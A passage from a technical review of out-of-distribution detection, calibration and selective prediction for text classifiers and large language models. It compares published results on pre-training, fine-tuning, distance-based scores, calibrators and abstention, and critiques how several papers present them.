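Pre-training helped on all three, but the networks with and without it also differed in other ways. Those without pre-training trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The pre-trained networks needed only 10 or 20 epochs of fine-tuning, without dropout. Their pre-training also used ImageNet's labels, whereas BERT learns from unlabelled text.

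The gain was smallest on Tiny ImageNet, the only dataset in this test for which the team removed the ID classes from the pre-training images. The larger gains on CIFAR might therefore come partly from pre-training on similar classes. However, in the team's experiments with mislabelled training images, removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from pre-training did not reduce the benefit, which is some evidence against this explanation.

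Architecture also affects detection, at least for images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned several pre-trained models on CIFAR-100 and used images from CIFAR-10, which has similar but distinct classes, as outliers. A convolutional network and a transformer, both pre-trained on the same large image collection, had almost the same accuracy (91.6% and 91.0%), but their AUROCs for confidence were 83.7% and 91.9%. MLP-Mixer, which is neither convolutional nor a transformer, reached 90.2%, so the advantage is not unique to transformers.

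The kind of pre-training made a similar difference to detection. Fort and colleagues compared two transformers of the same design with accuracies close to 89%. The AUROC for confidence was 88.8% after pre-training with labels and 81.3% after self-supervised pre-training. They also report that a pre-trained BERT reached an AUROC of 77% on a benchmark of genetic sequences, where the best previously published result was 66%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the 66% did not come from the same BERT without it.

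For text, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, compared a small GPT-2 trained from random weights on ID text with one that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the same text. Neither was a classifier, so the outlier score was perplexity:

| ID data | AUROC from scratch (%) | AUROC pre-trained (%) | FAR95 from scratch (%) | FAR95 pre-trained (%) |
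|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 28.3 | 33.8 |
| SST | 96.6 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 33.7 |
| ROSTD | 99.1 | 98.7 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

Pre-training made detection worse on every dataset. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pre-training text contains material like the outliers, so the pre-trained model assigns them higher probability. They also trained a third GPT-2 from random weights, using only ID text, to reproduce the pre-trained model's predictions and internal representations. Its AUROC was slightly higher than that of the other two models on all three datasets, so pre-training still contributed something useful.

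The image and text results are compatible because wide knowledge of language makes unfamiliar text easier to predict, which lowers its perplexity, but doesn't necessarily make a classifier more confident about it. Neither experiment measures how pre-training affects a text classifier's confidence, so neither shows how much of the 2020 result comes from pre-training.

### Detection without fine-tuning

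Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, isolated the contribution of pre-training by using RoBERTa-base without fine-tuning. They measured how far each new text's representation was from those of the ID training texts. They call this "zero-shot" detection because the model's weights don't change, but the method still needs ID texts for comparison, and its Mahalanobis version also uses their labels.

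For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model for 10 epochs with three objectives. The first was the ordinary classification loss. The second, task-adaptive pre-training, continued RoBERTa's hidden-word task on the ID text before using the ordinary loss. The third added a supervised contrastive loss, similar in aim to Zhou's.

Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the FPR95. In "News", some HuffPost news categories are the ID data and others are the outliers.

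| ID data → outliers | kNN, ordinary fine-tuning | kNN, no fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, ordinary fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 92.2, 41.0 | 100, 0 | 94.5, 28.5 | 100, 0 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDb | 95.1, 29.2 | 98.8, 1.9 | 96.1, 20.6 | 99.0, 1.2 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 86.5, 74.1 | 96.7, 21.0 | 89.3, 61.8 | 99.6, 0.4 |
| News → unseen news categories | 92.5, 46.5 | 81.6, 84.5 | 87.7, 46.7 | 55.0, 93.9 |

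With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, the model without fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 0% on all but one of the seven outlier sets, IMDb. The best fine-tuned model on RTE, trained with the supervised contrastive loss, still accepted 24.8% of RTE outliers. The gap was smaller on three of the seven sets, where fine-tuning with Zhou and colleagues' contrastive method and scoring by Mahalanobis distance let through only 0.5% to 1.5% of outliers.

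The order reverses on unseen news categories, where Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning is barely better than guessing and every fine-tuned model does much better. Xu and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in 2021 with detectors that used no task labels. This weakens Uppaal and colleagues' claim to be the first to apply distance scores directly to a pre-trained language model.

For the unseen news categories, the paper's main results table lists the same values for the ordinary and contrastive losses in all eight columns. The separate results by epoch suggest that these values belong to the contrastive loss. In those results, the ordinary loss has an AUROC of 92.4% with kNN and 88.7% with Mahalanobis distance after 10 epochs, so the duplication hardly affects the comparison with the unadapted model.

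The main results also come from single training runs. As evidence that they are stable, the paper gives averages over three runs for two of the outlier sets. But all 48 averages for fine-tuned models match the single-run values to the third decimal place, which is very unlikely if they include two further runs, so the averages are poor evidence of how much the results vary. The values for the unadapted model don't have this problem, because it involves no further training.

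### From one domain cluster to many class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each stage arranges the representations. Pre-training places texts from the same domain together, whatever their label. In the unadapted model, the class centres of 20 Newsgroups are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own class. The classes therefore overlap almost completely and form one compact cluster. Text from another domain forms a separate cluster, so it can be detected by its distance from the ID texts. An unseen news category falls inside the cluster of familiar news, so distance does little to distinguish it.

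Fine-tuning breaks up this single cluster, and after one epoch the class centres of 20 Newsgroups are about 91 degrees apart. An outlier from another domain is then likely to land between the class clusters and can be close to one of them. But fine-tuning makes unseen news categories easier to detect. Their average angle to the nearest class centre differs from that of ID categories by only 0.1 degrees before fine-tuning and by 12 degrees after one epoch. The model has learned which differences between news stories matter for their category, and some of those also distinguish the new categories from the old ones.

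The unadapted model, however, can't classify text, because its output layer has random weights. Its accuracy on 20 Newsgroups is 5.3%, about what guessing among 20 labels would give. Its highest softmax probability is just as meaningless, so negative confidence can't be used as a score. Linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the representations unchanged, reached about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of full fine-tuning.

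### Effects of longer fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning weakens the domain clusters, stopping it early might preserve them. The table shows how accuracy and AUROC changed between the first and tenth epochs of ordinary fine-tuning:

| ID data → outliers | Epochs | ID accuracy (%) | Confidence | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 1 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| | 10 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
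| IMDb → SST-2 | 1 | 93.8 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 95.1 |
| | 10 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| News → unseen categories | 1 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| | 10 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 88.7 |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping as a compromise between accuracy and detection. This works well for distance scores on IMDb, where one epoch gives almost the same accuracy as ten and a much better Mahalanobis AUROC. It is a poor compromise on 20 Newsgroups, where the Mahalanobis AUROC falls from 100% to 96.1% in the first epoch, which is most of its total decline. Stopping at that point leaves the AUROC only 1.6 points higher than further training would, and accuracy 6.7 points lower.

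Early stopping is the wrong advice for confidence, because longer fine-tuning raised its AUROC by 8 to 10 points on all three pairs, including the two where the distance scores got worse. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the gain, since accuracy on IMDb hardly changed. Longer training may widen the gaps between logits more for ID texts than for outliers, though the paper doesn't test this. Even after 10 epochs, confidence did worse than either distance score on every pair, so developers have little reason to train longer to improve it unless they can see only the model's probabilities and not its internal representations.

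The choice of fine-tuning objective had a smaller effect than whether the model was fine-tuned at all. On IMDb, the contrastive loss pushed the two class centres 168 degrees apart and packed each class to within about 4 degrees of its centre. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 86.5% on SST-2 outliers, compared with 89.3% for the ordinary loss. Tight class clusters don't guarantee better detection, since texts from another source can fall into the same clusters.

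### Whether newsgroup posts are too easy to recognise

Differences in length and layout may explain much of the perfect detection on 20 Newsgroups. Newsgroup posts average about 289 words, while the six outlier sets that the unadapted model detected perfectly consist of much shorter texts, such as single sentences, captions and requests to an assistant. IMDb, the one set it did not detect perfectly, is also the only one with similarly long texts. Posts can also contain quoted replies and signatures, which film reviews and captions lack.

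In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the same five outlier sets with two kinds of ID data. Mahalanobis distance on unadapted RoBERTa-base had an average FPR95 of 0.01% with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and 35.8% with SST-2, whose reviews average 19 tokens. Length was much less help with SST-2 because several of the outlier sets have texts of about the same length.

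Length can't fully explain how well the unadapted model detects outliers. It separated IMDb reviews from newsgroup posts with an AUROC of about 99%, although both are long and the model read at most 256 tokens of either. Differences in subject, style or layout must have been enough to tell them apart. One could test this directly by removing headers, quotations and signatures from the posts, cutting them to the length of the outliers and measuring detection again.

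### A wider comparison of shifts

Uppaal and colleagues tested only one background shift, from IMDb to SST-2. Chen and colleagues tested four, in both directions between these two film review datasets and between tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They also tested unseen classes in two news datasets and two sets of requests to an assistant. The table gives the average FPR95 for each group over five training runs, and lower is better. The last three rows show methods intended to do well on both background shifts and unseen classes.

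| Score on RoBERTa-base (except perplexity) | Background shift (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.9 | 56.9 |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Mahalanobis, linear probing then fine-tuning | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive loss with a margin | 51.7 | 37.6 |
| Both Mahalanobis scores combined (GNOME) | 36.9 | 36.1 |

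The trade-off appears again with Mahalanobis distance, which detects background shift much better before fine-tuning and unseen classes much better after it. But the average for background shift combines very different results. Without fine-tuning, at most 1.5% of outliers went undetected on the film review pairs, whose texts differ greatly in length, compared with 44% and 74% on the toxicity pairs. The phrase "near perfect" in the title of Uppaal's paper is therefore too generous for background shift in general.

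Results also depend on the pre-trained model. Without fine-tuning, the average FPR95 on background shift was 60.6% for BERT-base, 29.9% for RoBERTa-base and 58.7% for RoBERTa-large. Chen and colleagues credit RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT to more diverse pre-training data. That can't fully explain the lead, because RoBERTa-large's pre-training data was just as diverse and it did almost as badly as BERT. After fine-tuning, the three models were within 2 points of one another on unseen classes.

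### Why fine-tuning discards useful features

Chen and colleagues saved RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2 to find out whether fine-tuning removes the background features that mark a new source. At each point, they tested how well a simple classifier could predict, from RoBERTa's representations, the length of a sentence and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both became harder to predict and detection of IMDb reviews got worse, while accuracy on SST-2 rose.

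This is a correlation, so they also tried three ways to preserve the pre-trained features during fine-tuning. One used an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting, and another gave the output layer a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. These two lowered the FPR95 on background shift by less than 5 points. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning lowered it by 21 points but raised the FPR95 on unseen classes by 8 points. The results support the explanation, though most of the gap to the unadapted model remained.

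Linear probing followed by fine-tuning comes from research on accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training methods on ten shifts between image datasets. Full fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 85% on ID images and 59% on OOD images, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing. Their explanation uses a simple linear network, which a version with two inputs can illustrate:

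f(x) = v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the correct output is always x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has learned the right feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output weight v starts at 0. Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, and the network is then correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, but b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in every training example. With very small steps, fine-tuning ends at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network is still correct on its training data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 0.79 instead of 1.

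Kumar's remedy is to train the output layer first (linear probing). In the example, this brings v to 1, which leaves no training error, so the later fine-tuning doesn't change b₁. On the ten image shifts, this method raised OOD accuracy by 10 points and ID accuracy by 1 point over ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early would not help in the example, because v only climbs from 0 to 0.79 and the answer for (0, 1) is best at the end. Kumar and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their linear model in general.

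This doesn't conflict with Uppaal's advice on early stopping, which is about distances rather than accuracy. A distance score ignores the output layer and works best on other domains before any fine-tuning, so a model that has changed less keeps more of its ability to detect outliers. For the same reason, Kumar's theory doesn't fully explain the loss of detection. It predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs, which could even move the two groups apart. But in the text experiments, outliers from a background shift became harder to distinguish from ID texts, perhaps because both contain the words that fine-tuning teaches the model to use.

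### Combining the two models

A developer can also keep both versions of the model, using the fine-tuned one to classify and both to detect outliers. GNOME, a score proposed by Chen and colleagues, combines the Mahalanobis distances from the two models. Because these distances can have very different scales, GNOME standardizes each one using its mean and standard deviation on ID validation texts, then averages the results. Suppose ID texts have a mean distance of 100 with a standard deviation of 20 in the unadapted model, and a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10 in the fine-tuned one. A text with distances of 180 and 55 is 4 standard deviations above the mean in the first model and 0.5 in the second, so its score is 2.25.

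GNOME's average FPR95 over all eight pairs was 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the margin-based contrastive loss and 50.3% for Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning. GNOME was somewhat worse than the better of the two Mahalanobis scores on each type of shift, but a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose between them. GNOME runs two models, which doubles the computation. Combining five fine-tuned models still left an average FPR95 of 55.4%, so GNOME's gain doesn't come just from using more than one model.

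Part of the improvement can be had from the pre-trained model without fine-tuning. The main experiments represented a text by the output for a special token at its start. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the representations of all tokens in the first and last layers, the FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on unseen classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. The average of the two was then 41.8%, less than 6 points worse than GNOME with the same representations.

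These averages count every accepted text from a new source as a mistake, even when the classifier would label it correctly. Chen and colleagues defend this as a cautious policy where errors have serious consequences, because accuracy tends to fall on such text. If a developer would rather keep the correct answers, the detector should not use most of the features that fine-tuning discards.

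## Whether low confidence marks errors or outliers

Confidence can also serve as a score for error detection, which means telling inputs that a classifier labels wrongly from inputs that it labels correctly. A developer who wants to keep correct answers on text from a new source needs a score that finds mistakes, whether or not the input is an outlier. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might mislabel a sarcastic film review but correctly label a restaurant review, even though only the restaurant review is an outlier.

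### Finding errors and finding outliers

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same number for both purposes in 2017. For errors, the AUROC is the chance that a mislabelled test input has lower confidence than a correctly labelled one from the same source. The table sets these results beside those for outliers:

| Classifier | Inputs mislabelled (%) | AUROC, errors (%) | AUROC, outliers (%) | Mean confidence on errors (%) |
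|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 94 to 95 | 74 |
| 15 newsgroups | 7.3 | 89 | 75 | 53 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 92 | 77 |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 95 | 62 |
| Wall Street Journal tagging | 3.7 | 96 | 61 to 80 | 71 |

Low confidence can be a good sign of a classifier's errors but a poor sign of outliers. On newsgroup posts, it detected mistakes much better than it detected posts from unseen groups, possibly because a mislabelled post often falls between two familiar subjects, which splits the probability, while a post from an unseen group may not. The difference is larger for the part-of-speech tagger, at 96% for errors and 61% for words from weblogs. On film reviews, low confidence detected outliers better than errors, but the outliers there were other reviews, to which the labels still apply.

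Errors were rare on the six Reuters subjects, so the AUPR for errors was only 35%, although the AUROC was 89%.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold t and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(t) = (inputs with confidence above t) / (all inputs)

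risk(t) = (wrong answers among those inputs) / (inputs with confidence above t).

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

Take the eight confidences from the earlier example, but suppose that the four OOD inputs are restaurant reviews, so that every input has a correct label. Each row below shows the result if the system answers that review and all those above it:

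| Review | Confidence | Label given | Coverage (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.99 | right | 12.5 | 0 |
| Film | 0.97 | right | 25 | 0 |
| Restaurant | 0.95 | right | 37.5 | 0 |
| Film | 0.90 | right | 50 | 0 |
| Film | 0.85 | wrong | 62.5 | 20 |
| Restaurant | 0.80 | right | 75 | 17 |
| Restaurant | 0.65 | wrong | 87.5 | 29 |
| Restaurant | 0.60 | wrong | 100 | 38 |

The average of the eight risks, which approximates the area, is 12.8%. A random order would average 37.5%. The best possible order, with all three mistakes last, would still average 10.3%, because the area depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking.

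A perfect outlier detector would do worse than confidence here. It would accept only the four film reviews, for a coverage of 50% and a risk of 25%. At the same coverage, confidence has a risk of 0%, because it keeps a correctly classified restaurant review and drops the misclassified film review.

### Calibration

Selective prediction depends only on the order of the confidences, whereas calibration concerns their values. A classifier is calibrated if it correctly labels 70% of the inputs on which its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort inputs into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs.

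If the reviews above are split into two bins of four, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, and the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.725 and an accuracy of 0.25. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are about 0.05 and 0.475, and the ECE is their average, 26%. Bins of equal width, split at 0.75, would give 21%, so ECE values from studies that use different bins are not strictly comparable.

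Ranking the answers by these eight confidences still separates errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 93%. Conversely, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured calibration for BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller models built on GloVe word embeddings, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM. They trained each on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and a harder one. The tasks were inference between sentences, judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, and choosing the most plausible continuation from four. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the ECE, both in percent and averaged over five runs:

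| Test set | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 84.6, 1.0 | 88.3, 1.3 | 90.0, 2.5 | 91.2, 1.9 |
| MNLI (OOD) | 57.1, 8.8 | 60.9, 12.8 | 73.5, 7.0 | 78.8, 3.6 |
| Quora (ID) | 85.9, 3.4 | 87.8, 3.7 | 90.3, 2.7 | 91.1, 2.3 |
| Twitter (OOD) | 83.4, 9.8 | 84.0, 8.4 | 87.6, 8.5 | 86.7, 9.6 |
| SWAG (ID) | 46.8, 6.0 | 52.1, 7.0 | 79.4, 2.5 | 82.5, 1.8 |
| HellaSWAG (OOD) | 32.5, 40.4 | 32.1, 19.6 | 34.5, 12.6 | 41.7, 11.9 |

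Desai and Durrett conclude that pre-trained models are significantly better calibrated on OOD text. This is true on MNLI and HellaSWAG but not on the Twitter data, where all four models have similar calibration errors. The comparison also mixes the effects of pre-training and architecture, as the 2020 benchmark does.

The HellaSWAG result shows that BERT's confidence responds to difficulty, though not enough. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so BERT's mean confidence was between 77% and 82% on SWAG and at most 47% on HellaSWAG. Its confidence fell by at least 30 points while its accuracy fell by 45.

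Temperature scaling can correct miscalibration only on the kinds of text for which the developer has labelled examples. With a temperature chosen on ID data, the ECE of both transformers fell to between 0.8% and 1.1% on the ID test sets but stayed above 11% on HellaSWAG. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so no single value suits both.

Label smoothing trains the model to assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct label and spread the remaining 0.1 over the others. This lowered RoBERTa's expected calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. Training a model to be less confident improves its calibration on text where it was overconfident but worsens it elsewhere.

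### Abstaining when sources are mixed

Differences in calibration between sources cause trouble when a system receives text from more than one. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

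They compared confidence with a calibrator, a second classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD questions, with or without questions from an OOD dataset other than the one in the test. The table gives the share of questions that a system could answer at two levels of accuracy:

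| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| Confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and other OOD data | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Mean confidence over 30 dropout runs | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Best possible order | 74.9 | 66.6 |

Averaging over 30 dropout runs works like a vote among 30 variants of the model and takes 30 times the computation. Adding dropout results to the calibrator's inputs raised coverage further, to 60.0% and 35.0%.

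Confidence falls short because the same score corresponds to different accuracy on different datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. When the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, confidence did about as well as the calibrator.

Overall accuracy also hides a large difference between users. At the confidence threshold that gave 80% accuracy overall, 92% of the accepted SQuAD answers and 58% of the accepted OOD answers were correct. For someone who asked only OOD questions, about two in five accepted answers would be wrong.

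The outlier detector in the table used the same inputs and type of model as the calibrator, but Kamath and colleagues trained it to recognise SQuAD questions. They conclude that abstaining on every OOD question is too conservative. A perfect outlier detector would perform better than theirs, since the model would answer all the SQuAD questions and no others, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than confidence, but the detector could not reach 90% accuracy because it would provide no information about which SQuAD answers are wrong.

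Information about the source can still help predict errors. Removing passage length, which differs greatly between the datasets, lowered the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing the model's probabilities instead lowered it to 24.6%.

Neither confidence nor the calibrator reliably identified unanswerable questions that resemble the training questions. SQuAD 2.0 contains many of these, and a model trained only on answerable questions gets them all wrong. Using the calibrator to identify them gave an overall score of 54.0%, and using confidence gave 53.1%, both little better than the 48.9% from always giving the most common response.

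### Whether another score beats confidence

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared confidence with dropout, label smoothing and several calibrators on 17 datasets, using BERT-base throughout. They report that none of the alternatives consistently and considerably outperforms confidence. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent for confidence, 30 dropout runs and a random-forest calibrator, in that order:

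| Training data | ID | OOD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 2.0, 1.8, 2.0 | 31.7, 23.6, 31.1 | 60.9, 62.5, 61.2 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 6.1, 5.4, 6.2 | 40.5, 38.2, 39.8 | 63.9, 65.6, 65.0 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.7, 6.0, 6.2 | 46.7, 44.4, 45.9 | 33.7, 33.1, 33.3 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.8, 2.5, 2.6 | 23.3, 23.8, 22.5 | 32.4, 32.5, 33.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.5, 4.9, 5.2 | 16.5, 16.2, 14.2 | 28.4, 29.2, 29.6 |
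| DNLI (inference in dialogue) | 7.4, 6.7, 3.9 | 53.6, 53.7, 52.4 | 51.9, 53.2, 52.9 |

The general conclusion is fair, but the results favour the alternatives a little more than Varshney and colleagues suggest. The calibrator beats confidence on OOD data in all six rows, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Dropout beats confidence on ID data in all six rows, and on OOD data for Quora by 8 points. Varshney and colleagues write that every alternative does worse than confidence on adversarial data, but the calibrator and dropout both do slightly better in the SQuAD row.

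The study also leaves out the conditions in which Kamath and colleagues saw the largest gain. It trains the calibrators on ID data alone and reports each kind of test data separately. Kamath and colleagues also found almost no advantage without a mixture of sources, so the results of the two studies agree more closely than their conclusions. A developer whose inputs come from one source has little reason to replace confidence with a trained calibrator. Doing so is probably worthwhile when inputs come from several sources and some labelled text from outside the training source is available.

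On adversarial data, the choice of score hardly matters. With every score in the study, both classifiers for duplicate and equivalent sentences have areas under the risk-coverage curve above 60%. Averaged over all levels of coverage, they are therefore wrong more often than right, although the task has only two labels.

### Answer probabilities of large language models

A large language model that answers a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each letter, and the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured this confidence in 14 models fine-tuned for chat on five sets of questions. Most models were overconfident, but their confidence tended to be higher on correct answers. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from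 51.8% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly.

More accurate models were usually better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones (a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC), but accuracy showed no clear relation to calibration error (−0.21). In one exception to the first trend, SOLAR 10.7B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (67% against 59%) but had a lower AUROC (60% against 71%). All 14 models are old by now, so applying the trend to current models is an extrapolation.

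Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost c points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p exceeds c/(1 + c), or two-thirds for c = 2. An overconfident model's probabilities can't be compared directly with this cutoff, so the team chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions. With c = 2, abstaining below the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. With c = 1, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points, because answering was the better choice for most questions anyway.

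Much of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.9%, but average expected calibration error rose from 6.2% to 22.0%. Most of this increase came from the training itself, and about 2.7 points came from presenting the question in chat format.

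When asked how confident they were in a given answer, models reported higher confidence if the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than if it appeared in the user's message. The same happened with GPT-5.2, where the difference was 8 to 22 points depending on how the question was asked.

The training objective may explain this. Suppose that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that a model gives A with probability q. Pre-training minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct answer), here −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals the true probability, 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, when the model is certain of A.

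Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, developed a fuller theory of this kind and tested it in over 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. Pre-trained models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while many post-trained models were overconfident. The pre-trained Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers.

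Newer training methods are designed to avoid this drawback. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that training on automatically checkable answers makes models too confident in wrong answers, and that separating the objectives for reasoning and calibration largely prevents this without loss of accuracy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model also states its confidence and the reward depends on how well its stated confidence matches the outcome.

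It is less clear whether post-training damages the ranking. Plaut and colleagues argue that it distorts the information in the probabilities without erasing it, but they tested only post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models before and after post-training but measured calibration rather than ranking, so neither study shows whether the same model ranked its answers better before post-training.

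The probability of the final answer is also less useful when a model first writes out its reasoning. After a wrong step such as "12 × 7 = 74, so the total is", the model may give 74 a probability close to 1. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on school-level mathematics, including models trained to reason at length. For every model and dataset, averaging the probabilities of all the words in the response gave a lower ECE than using the answer alone, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Rescaling the confidences with a small labelled set, often only 50 questions, reduced ECE on similar questions but carried over unevenly to other datasets and models.

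### Which inputs deserve a flag

The case for caring only about errors is strongest when the penalties for a wrong answer and an abstention are known. If the penalty is W for a wrong answer and A for an abstention, the system should answer when the chance of being right exceeds 1 − A/W, whether or not the text is familiar. Desai and Durrett add that OOD detection assumes a clear division between domains, whereas calibration also makes sense when text changes gradually.

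But the rule requires the true chance of being right, which depends on where the question comes from. Suppose a wrong answer is three times as bad as an abstention, so that the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. In Kamath's experiment, an answer given with a confidence of 0.6 has an 80% chance of being right if the question is from SQuAD, but 45% if it is from another source. The system should answer the SQuAD question and abstain on the other. So even a developer who cares only about errors can use signs that an input is unfamiliar.

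The argument for flagging an unfamiliar input even when the classifier labels it correctly is that nobody yet knows how often it labels such inputs correctly. A hospital may have found that a classifier is 95% accurate on one department's reports when its confidence exceeds 0.9. That figure is little evidence of its accuracy on another department's reports, and a few correct answers there would not establish a new figure. Hendrycks and Gimpel also use medical diagnosis as their example of a task where a classifier may be confidently wrong on cases it should pass to a person. The drawback of flagging unfamiliar inputs is that staff must read many reports the classifier would have labelled correctly.

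Abstaining when an error is likely suits high-volume work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice, such as counting favourable reviews or showing answers next to the passages that support them. The developer can label a sample from each new source and adjust the threshold. Flagging unfamiliar inputs suits work in which an error does serious harm, or in which the system is approved only for a specified kind of text. It also suits a virtual assistant that receives requests outside its list of intents. Every label it could give them is wrong, so it should abstain under either approach.

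A model can flag an input and still answer. For example, a review classifier can label a restaurant review and also save it for a person to check. This keeps the correct label and gives the developer data to measure accuracy on the new source.

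## Outlier detection with large generative models

A film review classifier chooses between two labels, so its highest probability shows how strongly it favours its answer. A generative model that summarises news articles writes one token at a time, and each step involves a softmax over its whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. A 20-token summary therefore has 20 highest probabilities, one for each step. To get a single outlier score, a developer has to combine them or use something else the model computes.

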